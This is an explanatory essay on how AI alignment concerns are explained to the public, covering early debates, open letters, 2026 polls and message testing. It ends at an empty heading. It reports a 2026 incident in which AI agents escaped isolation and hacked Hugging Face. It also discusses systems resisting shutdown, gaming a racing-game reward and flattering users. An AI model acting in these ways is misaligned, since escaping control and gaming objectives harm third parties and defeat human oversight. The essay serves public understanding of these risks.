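# Explaining AI Alignment Concerns to Non-Specialists, and Judging the Objection That They Are Premature

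## What the concern is and how it reached the public

An AI system is *aligned* when it pursues what its developers or users intend; otherwise it is *misaligned*. The *alignment concern* is that capable AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended and that this could do serious harm, in the worst case to everyone alive. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to explain this concern to the public since the early 1950s, and the heads of several large AI companies have joined them in the last few years. Other scientists and many people outside the field reply that the concern is premature, overstated or a distraction from the harm AI already does. Both the concern and the reply had appeared in print by 1960, in much the same form as today.

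Two words in the definition need explaining. A chess program has the "goal" of winning in the sense that its moves lead toward a win against many different opponents. The word means only that here, and doesn't imply consciousness or desire. "Intend" is ambiguous because the user and the developer may intend different things. If a fraudster gets a chatbot to write a convincing fake invoice, the system has done what its user wanted and what its developer forbade. Most people who write about alignment call that misuse, and worry instead about behaviour that nobody intended.

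### Three claims in one

The alignment concern combines at least three claims, though people tend to discuss it as a single proposition to believe or not. The first is that AI systems can acquire unintended goals. The second is that a capable system with such a goal may resist correction, which means acting to stop people from changing it or switching it off. The third is that the result could be a catastrophe in which people lose control of the system, so that they can no longer correct, restrain or shut it down, and deaths on an enormous scale follow.

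These claims need different evidence. Researchers can look for unintended goals in existing systems, and they can set up situations in which a system has a chance to resist correction. They can't run the catastrophe as an experiment, so the claim about it has to be supported mostly by argument.

Explanations of the concern can run several claims together. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, the host Spencer Greenberg asked Nate Soares for the basic argument that AI will kill people. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. He began by saying that developers grow AI systems more than they craft them, and a few sentences later he had reached "we die as a side effect". He then divided the answer himself into separate questions about how AI gets smarter,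 why it would want strange things, why that would kill people and by what means. Each question needs its own answer, because accepting one step does not give a listener a reason to accept the next.

A recent case shows why it is useful to keep these claims separate. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped the isolation its developers had set up and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, reads the incident as a small version of what people worried about AI have long described, in which agents pursue a task without malice or any regard for federal law. The incident is good evidence that systems can pursue their tasks in ways nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that they resist correction, because OpenAI noticed nothing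 until Hugging Face told it, and so was not trying to switch the agents off while they worked. It bears only indirectly on catastrophe, by showing how much such agents can do before anyone notices.

### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

An unintended goal can come from a badly written objective. Developers have to turn what they want into something a computer can score, and the score leaves things out. The physicist Sean Carroll, who hosts the podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, describes asking an AI for something and realising at the end that there were "constraints that we forgot to mention". Greenberg gives the example of a racing game whose designers reward points and expect the program to finish the race. The program finds a glitch that lets it collect points by going in circles, which fully meets the objective it was given.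 A better objective would fix the problem, at least in a game, where somebody is watching and can start again.

Even with a well-written objective, a system can learn the wrong goal in training. Developers build a modern AI system by running a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing it line by line. Whatever goal the finished system has is a by-product of this process, and nobody can yet reliably identify it from the numbers. Several goals can earn the same score. Soares gives the example of chatbots rewarded in training for a thumbs-up from users. If none of those users was prone to psychosis, the ratings fit "help the user" and "flatter the user" about equally well. The difference shows only later, when a user in a crisis needs to be told to get some sleep and the chatbot tells him he is the chosen one. Soares also points to evolution,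 which gave people a taste for sugar and fat because it led their ancestors to eat well. People later invented foods like Oreos, which satisfy that taste without providing good nutrition. Soares admits that the line between a bad objective and a wrongly learned goal is blurry, since one could also call the thumbs-up a bad objective, but he thinks learned goals are the more pressing problem in current systems.

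He concludes from this that a system's apparent helpfulness in training is no evidence of whether it has the right goal, because a system whose goal merely overlaps with the right one would also appear helpful. This is true only in situations where both goals lead to the same action.

Testers can look for situations in which the rival explanations predict different behavior, and each situation where the system behaves well rules out some of them. But they cannot try every situation, especially not those that will arise only once a system is far more capable.

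People who hold the concern argue that an unintended goal could be dangerous, not just useless, because many different goals give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, above all to keep running and to gain resources. This is called *instrumental convergence*. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, using the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, and more computing power helps it win. So if it plans well enough, it has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire other computers, even if it aims only to win at chess and has no hatred of people or instinct for survival. But a system may never act on that reason if it does not plan far ahead, or if training has made deference to people a strong goal in its own right. Much of the dispute about resistance to correction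 is over how far real systems resemble the chess robot or these exceptions.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The fear of machines taking over began in fiction. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, traces it to the English writer Samuel Butler in 1863 and to the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, whose 1920 play shows robots rebelling and wiping out humanity.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, raised the concern on BBC radio. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the Third Programme on 15 May 1951, he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not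 astronomically remote" and placed it loosely within the next thousand years, if it came at all. Around the same time, he gave a lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. In it he went further, saying he expected machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Turing worried about machines that outclass people. He did not argue that they would pursue the wrong thing, but he supplied one part of that later argument. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people know how to order it to perform. Turing accepted that a machine does what people order, but he denied that they must know what will follow from their orders.

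Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), brought this much closer to the modern concern. He lectured on it to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959 and published the text in *Science* on 6 May 1960, as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. As evidence that machines can exceed their designers, he cited a learning program that could beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He then argued that machines work so fast that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. Their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", and an off switch won't help if they don't know in time that they should use it.

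Wiener then turned to the purposes people give machines. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another example, a military machine learns from war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants, and it wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also touched on resistance to correction through an uncomfortable comparison with slavery. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought nobody could have both completely.

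Arthur Samuel of IBM published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Samuel had written a celebrated checkers program that learned from play, the kind of machine Wiener had based his argument on. Samuel's main argument, as extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, it puts out only what someone has put in. Any "intentions" it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

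Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine will spontaneously develop a will of its own, but a weaker one to Wiener, whose bottle factory has no will and ruins its owner by carrying out its program. Wiener had opened his article by rejecting the maxim that Samuel used against him, so the two men were partly restating a disagreement over what it means to have "put in" a result. Samuel also concedes more than he may have noticed when he mentions subsidiary intentions. Omohundro's robot is told to win games and has rules for working out what helps to win them, and that is how it arrives at a reason to avoid being switched off.

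Samuel's view proved more accurate for the decades that followed. In the abstract of a 1962 article, *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments from 1981, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and described them as an almost paranoid obsession. He also pointed out that as late as 1952 Wiener had expected computers to remain severely limited and largely incapable of information processing. Wiener had set no date for his catastrophe, so twenty years without one do not refute him, but they do suggest that someone can be right about a mechanism and still predict poorly when it will matter.

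Few members of the public read *Science*, so most who learned of this exchange probably did so from a newspaper. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces some of the clippings, with headlines such as "Machines That Think Held Evil" and, in 1960, "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat". According to the same article, Wiener drafted an essay for *The New York Times* in 1949, warning that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. The editor turned down two drafts, then wanted to combine them, and Wiener gave up. In a later interview with *U.S. News & World Report*, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that machines could "definitely" get the upper hand and blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness". In October 1964 the business magazine *Fortune* ran a feature on the subject, Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?*, which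 opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

### Books and open letters, 2014 to 2026

For decades afterwards, the concern appeared mainly in specialist writing. In the mid-1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good added the idea that a machine able to design better machines might improve itself so fast that people lose control of it. The concern also had critics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of the objections, lists in its bibliography a reply to critics that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003.

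Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger readership. A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at almost every cognitive task. Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued that such a system could have practically any final goal, that instrumental convergence would make most of those goals dangerous, and that people might get only one chance to solve the problem of controlling it, before it existed. He wrote for academics and serious general readers, and Elon Musk was among those who publicly recommended the book. It also helped spread the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Five years later Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made a related case in *Human Compatible*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated the existence of Russell's book as news in itself,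 proof that top scientists now thought the subject worth writing books about. That is a fair point about the concern's standing in the field, but it doesn't show that the concern is correct.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter known as the pause letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, but no major laboratory paused. The letter listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control, so readers could not tell from a signature which of these worried the signatory most.

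The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, took the opposite approach that May, publishing a single 22-word sentence that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable systems. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, also signed. Because the sentence gives no mechanism, probability or policy, people who would have disagreed about all three could sign it. It is strong evidence that many experts took the catastrophe claim seriously, but it reveals little about their reasons.

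Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of his institute, were much more explicit in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, which Singal notes became a bestseller. The book is for general readers, and its title is nearly its thesis. When speaking, Soares adds a condition that the title omits. He predicts death from superhuman AI built "using anything remotely like modern methods" and with anything like the present understanding. He and Yudkowsky want an international halt to the work. A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The prohibition had no fixed end date, whereas the pause letter had asked for six months. Hinton and Bengio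 signed again, this time alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, Prince Harry, and tens of thousands of members of the public.

In July 2026, industry employees followed with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable systems). Their signatures are hard to weigh as evidence. Employees may see systems before the public does, and they take a professional risk by speaking, but they may also hold shares that gain value when people believe the technology is enormously powerful. When a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off another wave of coverage that September, the British magazine *Prospect* objected, correctly by that point, that the warning contained nothing new.

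### Objections that sound alike

People confuse the different replies as easily as they confuse the claims. Those who say "It is too early to worry" accept that the danger may be real one day but think that day is far off. The best-known version compares the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. To support this objection, they need to estimate both how long it will be until dangerous systems exist and how long protective measures take to develop and put in place, which is called the *lead time*.

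The objection that the danger is overstated does not depend on dates in the same way. People who make it reject one of the three claims or think others give that claim far too high a probability. Samuel made this kind of objection to Wiener when he wrote that the machine "will not and cannot" do such things without instructions. The psychologist Steven Pinker later made it in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, and a forecast of rapid progress does not answer his argument.

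Other critics object to the effects of the warnings. According to the *distraction hypothesis*, talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now. Prospect lists such harms, from stolen intellectual property to lost jobs. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" will "lose sight of where the real power lies". The hypothesis is about attention and politics, so it could be right or wrong whether or not the alignment concern is true.

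Some critics object that warnings about AI are self-serving. Prospect argues that the industry gains from the idea that its product is almost too powerful to handle, and the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists believe industry insiders too readily while ignoring critical voices. This is a reason to discount claims that rest only on a company's word, but not to discount arguments that readers can check for themselves. Reassurances can be self-serving too. Singal observes that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has more reason than almost anyone to want the public calm.

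Someone can accept all three claims and still think it is too early to legislate, arguing that nobody yet knows which rules would help and that bad ones are hard to repeal. Conversely, a legislator can think extinction very unlikely and still want companies to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because a reporting system costs little and takes time to build.

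## Measuring what an audience believes and whether a message changes it

Someone explaining the alignment concern needs to know what the audience already believes, and later whether the explanation changed those beliefs. Opinion polls help measure existing beliefs, but they are easy to misread. In 2026, American pollsters published figures from 22% to 73% that a hurried reader could mistake for the share of the public who fear that AI will end humanity. Testing whether a message worked requires an experiment, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

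### Six polls from 2026

The table below lists six US polls. The polling company YouGov ran the first in late winter. The second was for The Argument, an online magazine, whose data director Lakshya Jain presented it in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The other four date from September and October, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. The firm Public First ran one for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives its figures. The others are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

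| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | 18 February to 1 March | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned, 45% not |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
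| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News | published 18 September | adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry; even more worry about people using AI for harm |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24 to 27 September | 1,202 adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
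| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | published 8 October | adults | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

### What the questions measure

Quinnipiac asked about concern, while The Argument asked about likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can sensibly call it unlikely and still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. So the 73% and the 27% may reflect much the same views. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from Quinnipiac's result that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, which is fair only if "a risk" includes a very small one.

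Politico's figure for the share of respondents who see a risk to humanity depends on which answers are counted. It is 17% if only "almost certain" counts, 37% if "significant" is added, and 63% if "moderate" is added as well. All three are accurate, so a reader who sees one needs to know which answers it combines.

Some questions miss people who are worried but not certain. On almost the same days as The Argument's poll, YouGov (2026) asked people whether they agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed, and YouGov concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. But someone who gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of killing everyone should disagree that it *will*. Asking for a probability avoids this problem, but the typical answer then depends on which summary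 statistic is used. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, while the median was about 15%.

The answer options matter as much as the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 55% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gallup (2026) found that only 39% said AI does more harm than good, but it also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% did. Quinnipiac offered no such option, which probably explains most of the gap, though Gallup's question was also not limited to daily life.

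Most of these polls don't isolate the alignment concern either. When Quinnipiac made people choose in September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The AP-NORC question is broader still. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. People who think AI is developing "too fast" may be worried about job losses, data centres or extinction.

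Pollsters also recruit their samples differently. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers, whereas YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and weights the answers to match the population. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison, citing one that found 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, when Pew Research Center got 3% from the same question on a randomly recruited panel. People who answer carelessly or as a joke can inflate the share giving a rare, extreme answer several times over, but they have little effect on the size of a majority. The published margin of error doesn't include this problem, because it allows only for chance in who ends up in the sample.

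### Whether concern rose after September 2026

Comparing polls that asked different questions on different dates doesn't measure a change in opinion. Setting The Argument's 27% in June against Quinnipiac's 73% in September would suggest that fear of extinction had nearly tripled. Comparing two Quinnipiac polls would suggest that concern had fallen, from 80% of Americans concerned about AI in general in March to 73% concerned about human survival in September. Even small changes of wording can matter. YouGov found 71% saying in early May that AI was advancing too fast, and 65% on a similar question three weeks later.

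To measure a rise, a pollster has to repeat the same question with the same answer options and the same kind of sample. YouGov has done this with a question about human extinction. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The 41% from early 2026 doesn't belong in this series because the question was about "a technology", which could mean nuclear weapons or an engineered virus. YouGov appears not to have repeated the AI question since June 2025.

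Two broader poll series do span September 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share saying AI would do "more harm than good" in daily life went from 55% in March to 53% in late September. The polls had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the margin on the difference between them is nearly 5 points, and a 2-point fall is little evidence of a real change. Reuters and Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share who saw the effect as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll ending on 20 September. The later poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 4 points.

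YouGov itself saw more movement, and published its poll of 18 to 21 September under the title *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). All of this evidence is compatible with a modest rise in overall concern about AI, but not with a surge. Nobody can yet say whether fear of extinction in particular rose.

The larger shift came before the summer's incidents. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" share rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life grew from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. For people aged 30 and over, most of that growth came in the first two years. The choice of starting point can also create a trend. Gallup's "more harm than good" share was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and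 39% in 2026, so an advocate could report an 8-point rise since 2025, while a sceptic could report no change since 2023.

### Concern and salience

*Salience* is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, as distinct from how worried they say they are when asked. The Argument measured both in the same poll. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely without putting AI in their top two.

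If 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI as a priority, then about 2% do both. That is around 7% of the people who think extinction likely, compared with 6% of all voters. Because of rounding, the true figure could be as low as 4% or as high as 11%, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to be a very weak guide to whether a voter treats AI as a priority. Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, since an issue can be third or fourth on someone's list and still matter to them.

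Rethink Priorities (2023) found a similar gap three years earlier. In an April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults, it estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, argues that at least 22% should be worrying a lot. This seems hasty, because only 9% thought extinction moderately likely within ten years, and people rarely worry day to day about something they think is decades away.

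Another explanation is that many people hold these beliefs loosely. Android Central (2025) reported on a YouGov poll for Yahoo in which a majority expected AI to destroy humanity one day, while 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true, because people could destroy themselves using a machine less intelligent than they are, but probably few respondents had reasoned that way. Others may see no point in ranking a problem they can't influence. The truck driver who talked about self-driving trucks also told Ortutay and Sanders that he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

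Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see it in their lives, after which opinion can move fast. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania fits this quite well. The center asked a randomly recruited panel the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, with a 95% interval on the change of about 7 to 17 points. People can see and hear a data centre from their homes, but data centres were also becoming a campaign issue, so experience may not be the only cause.

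We don't know whether salience has risen since September. Repeating The Argument's ranking question would show this, but no repeat seems to have appeared. Other polls don't answer the question. AP-NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but respondents could say the same of as many goals as they liked, and most also rated economic growth and the environment highly. Reuters and Ipsos found that 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, but this measures attention, and people follow plenty of news that doesn't affect their vote.

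A ranking of dangers also differs from a ranking of political issues. In August 2025 YouGov let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and nuclear war led with 55%, ahead of climate change at 34%. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, doesn't give people a list. Since December 2022 it has asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It counts how many mention AI or something close to it, such as robots, which shows who makes the connection unprompted. If most of an audience doesn't make that connection, an explainer should start with more basic explanation than they would for an audience that already worries about AI but has other priorities.

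### How to test a message

Suppose an organisation wants to test whether its one-page explanation of the alignment concern raises support for a law that makes companies report incidents. Before collecting any data, it writes down which question will decide whether the page worked and which answers will count as support. It does this first because, even if the page has no effect, a survey with twenty outcome questions will on average show one "significant" difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

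A computer then assigns each participant at random to read either the page or something else. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, earlier opinions and every other trait, including those nobody measured. The second group, called the control group, usually reads a text of similar length on an unrelated subject, or another version of the page if the aim is to compare the two. Researchers have used this design to compare ways of framing AI danger and to check whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms.

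The control group is necessary because people's answers can change even when they see no message. People in Annenberg's panel answered a question about AI's impact on the country twice, four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The overall result hardly changed, but many individuals changed their answers, some in one direction and some in the other. News can also shift everyone's answers in the same direction during a test, and only a control group shows by how much.

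Both groups answer the same question about the law, with no hint that the reading should have affected their answer. They answer it again a few weeks later, because persuasion often fades and an effect that disappears within days is of little use to someone hoping to influence a vote. Some people won't come back for the follow-up. Annenberg kept 93% of its panel over four months, but a cheap one-off sample will usually lose more. If the readers who disliked the page are the ones who drop out, the page will seem more persuasive than it was.

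The size of the groups determines what the test can detect. With 500 people in each group and support near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, about 6 points. If 50% of the control group and 58% of the readers support the law, the estimated effect is 8 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 14. The page probably helped, but it could have helped a little or a lot.

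A test with a 6-point margin of error will miss a true 6-point effect about half the time, because chance makes the measured difference smaller than the true one that often. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 points here. That is a lot to expect from one page of text. If the true effect is 3 points, the test will detect it only about one time in six, and the measured effect will then be at least 6 points, twice the true one. Detecting a 3-point effect reliably takes about 4,400 people per group.

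The organisation can also get a more precise estimate from the same people by asking the outcome question before the reading as well as after, and adjusting for the first answer. If the two answers correlate at 0.64, as in Annenberg's panel, this cuts the margin of error from about 6 points to just under 5. But some people will stick to their first answer to be consistent, and others will guess what the study is about.

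The choice of outcome matters as much as the sample. Concern about AI is already high, so a page that raises it slightly may have no political effect. A test could instead measure salience by asking people to name their top issues. If The Argument's 6% is the baseline, a comparison of two groups of 500 would reliably detect a rise only if the page nearly doubled that share, to about 11%.

### A pilot that measured change by asking about it

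Wilson's pilot study shows what goes wrong without these precautions. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, recruited 20 friends and relatives and 80 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. He assigned each person one of four short texts: a summary of expert warnings, an explanation of literal goals and instrumental convergence, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned. Wilson calls it a "definitive finding" that short explanations can influence people's concern.

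The 79% comes from asking people whether the reading had affected their concern. To answer accurately, they had to remember how concerned they were three minutes earlier, compare that with how they felt now, and judge whether the text had caused any difference. They had also just read a warning at the request of someone who plainly hoped it would work. The answer scale also favored reports of increased concern. It offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one option for "less", so someone choosing at random would report increased concern 60% of the time. Everyone in the study read a warning, so we can't tell how many people would have said the same after reading about something else.

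Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so the pilot can in principle compare them. The story about losing control scored highest, with an average shift of 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, against 1.24 for the text on literal goals. But with 25 people per text, the differences were not statistically significant, as Wilson acknowledges. He also interprets an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 for concern as a moderate impact of the material. But this statistic measures how far the four texts differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same amount, however large. In groups this small, chance alone typically produces a value of around 0.18, close to Wilson's figure of 0.176 for support for regulation.

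The study was still useful as a pilot because it showed that people would read the texts and that few said they had become less worried. A controlled test could be an inexpensive next step. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each participant from Prolific, so a test with 500 readers and 500 controls would cost roughly $1,600 before any follow-up.

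## Explaining the problem in plain language

People usually explain the alignment concern with a story or a comparison, since few listeners will sit through an account of how training works. The same few recur: King Midas, a machine that makes paperclips, something that people grow, gorillas, and a tiger cub. Each makes part of the concern easy to grasp but leaves something out and can mislead listeners about what the worry is.

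### King Midas and the genie

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Stuart Russell has probably done more than anyone to associate this myth with AI. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he also put the idea in mathematical terms. If an outcome depends on *n* variables but the objective includes only *k* of them, a system that optimises the objective will often set the remaining variables to extreme values.

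A farmer with 100 hectares to divide between wheat and woodland asks a program to maximise the wheat harvest. The objective doesn't mention woodland, and every hectare of trees means less wheat, so the program's best plan has no trees. The objective doesn't mention the colour of the barn either, but the program has no reason to change it because it doesn't affect the harvest. Things left out of the objective suffer only if they compete with it. Russell compares getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" to the stories of Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp.

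Wiener had used such tales in 1960. One was "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs, in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation when a machine kills his son. Another was the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, which fits less well because the genie has vowed to kill the man who frees him, and the other tales don't need a malicious character.

These stories support the claim that AI systems can acquire unintended goals, in particular through a badly written objective. Such an objective is easy to write by mistake. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020), the AI scientist Dorsa Sadigh says that anyone on the street would ask a self-driving car for "collision avoidance". A car could meet that objective by never leaving the garage.

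The Midas comparison no longer fits AI well, because today's chatbots don't take requests so literally. An article by the Future of Life Institute gives a similar example, in which a household robot is asked for a high-protein dinner and cooks the cat because its owner forgot to buy meat. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing a podcast with Russell, explained that AI "lacks common sense" and does whatever people have asked. That was a fair description of many systems at the time, but today's chatbots can explain why the owner wouldn't want the cat cooked. Soares is more worried that AI will learn the wrong goals. He told Clearer Thinking that the same chatbots that flatter users in a crisis give the right answer when asked what such a user should hear. Listeners who have heard only about Midas will probably conclude that people should word their requests more carefully, which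 wouldn't correct wrongly learned goals.

The Midas story doesn't help explain resistance to correction either, because in Ovid's version the god lets Midas wash the gift off in a river. Russell's fuller statement, which AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces, goes beyond the myth and makes the same point about survival and resources that Omohundro made with his chess robot. Other people usually leave that point out when they retell the story.

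### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence, so that its top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. According to Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips*, the serious point of this silly scenario is that an AI need not have human-like motives.

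Bostrom's story is mainly about resistance and catastrophe. It starts from an unintended goal and traces the consequences. The system would need all the matter it could get, and it would have to stop anyone from diverting it from its goal. Both conclusions depend heavily on the goal having no upper limit. A system built to make only a thousand paperclips would have much less reason to take over a planet. Developers also train current systems on a huge variety of tasks, rather than giving them a single quantity to maximise for ever. The story also assumes that the system has the power to rebuild the earth.

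The most useful point in the paperclip story is that a machine can understand what people want without having it as a goal. Listeners often miss this because the paperclips distract them. Many object that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would be clever enough to see that nobody wanted this, but it might see that and do it anyway. Others conclude that the danger is a foolish order from a careless company. For a listener who won't accept the idea of superintelligence, Wiener's bottle factory is a better example, because it ruins its owner without being intelligent at all.

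### "Grown, not built"

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recommends the line "AI is grown, not built". She works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, and credits the phrase to *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Connor Leahy and others. Soares makes the same point with the phrase "grown rather than crafted". He explains that if an AI system tries to escape from a laboratory during a test, nobody can find a line of code reading "escape lab equals true" and change it to false, because the behaviour came from training. García Martínez quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that people now understand "maybe" 3% of how these systems work.

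This is the most accurate of the popular explanations, since it is nearly a plain description. It supports the claim that a developer could fail to notice an unintended goal or be unable to remove it, but it gives no reason to think the goal would be bad. Farmers grew wheat for thousands of years without understanding its genes and got roughly what they wanted. AI developers also have forms of control that farmers lack, because they can copy a system exactly, run the copies through thousands of tests and go back to an earlier version.

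The word "grown" may suggest that the system is alive and has a survival instinct. It can also make developers sound like bystanders, though they choose the training data, decide which outputs score well and write the instructions the system gets before each conversation.

### Gorillas and tiger cubs

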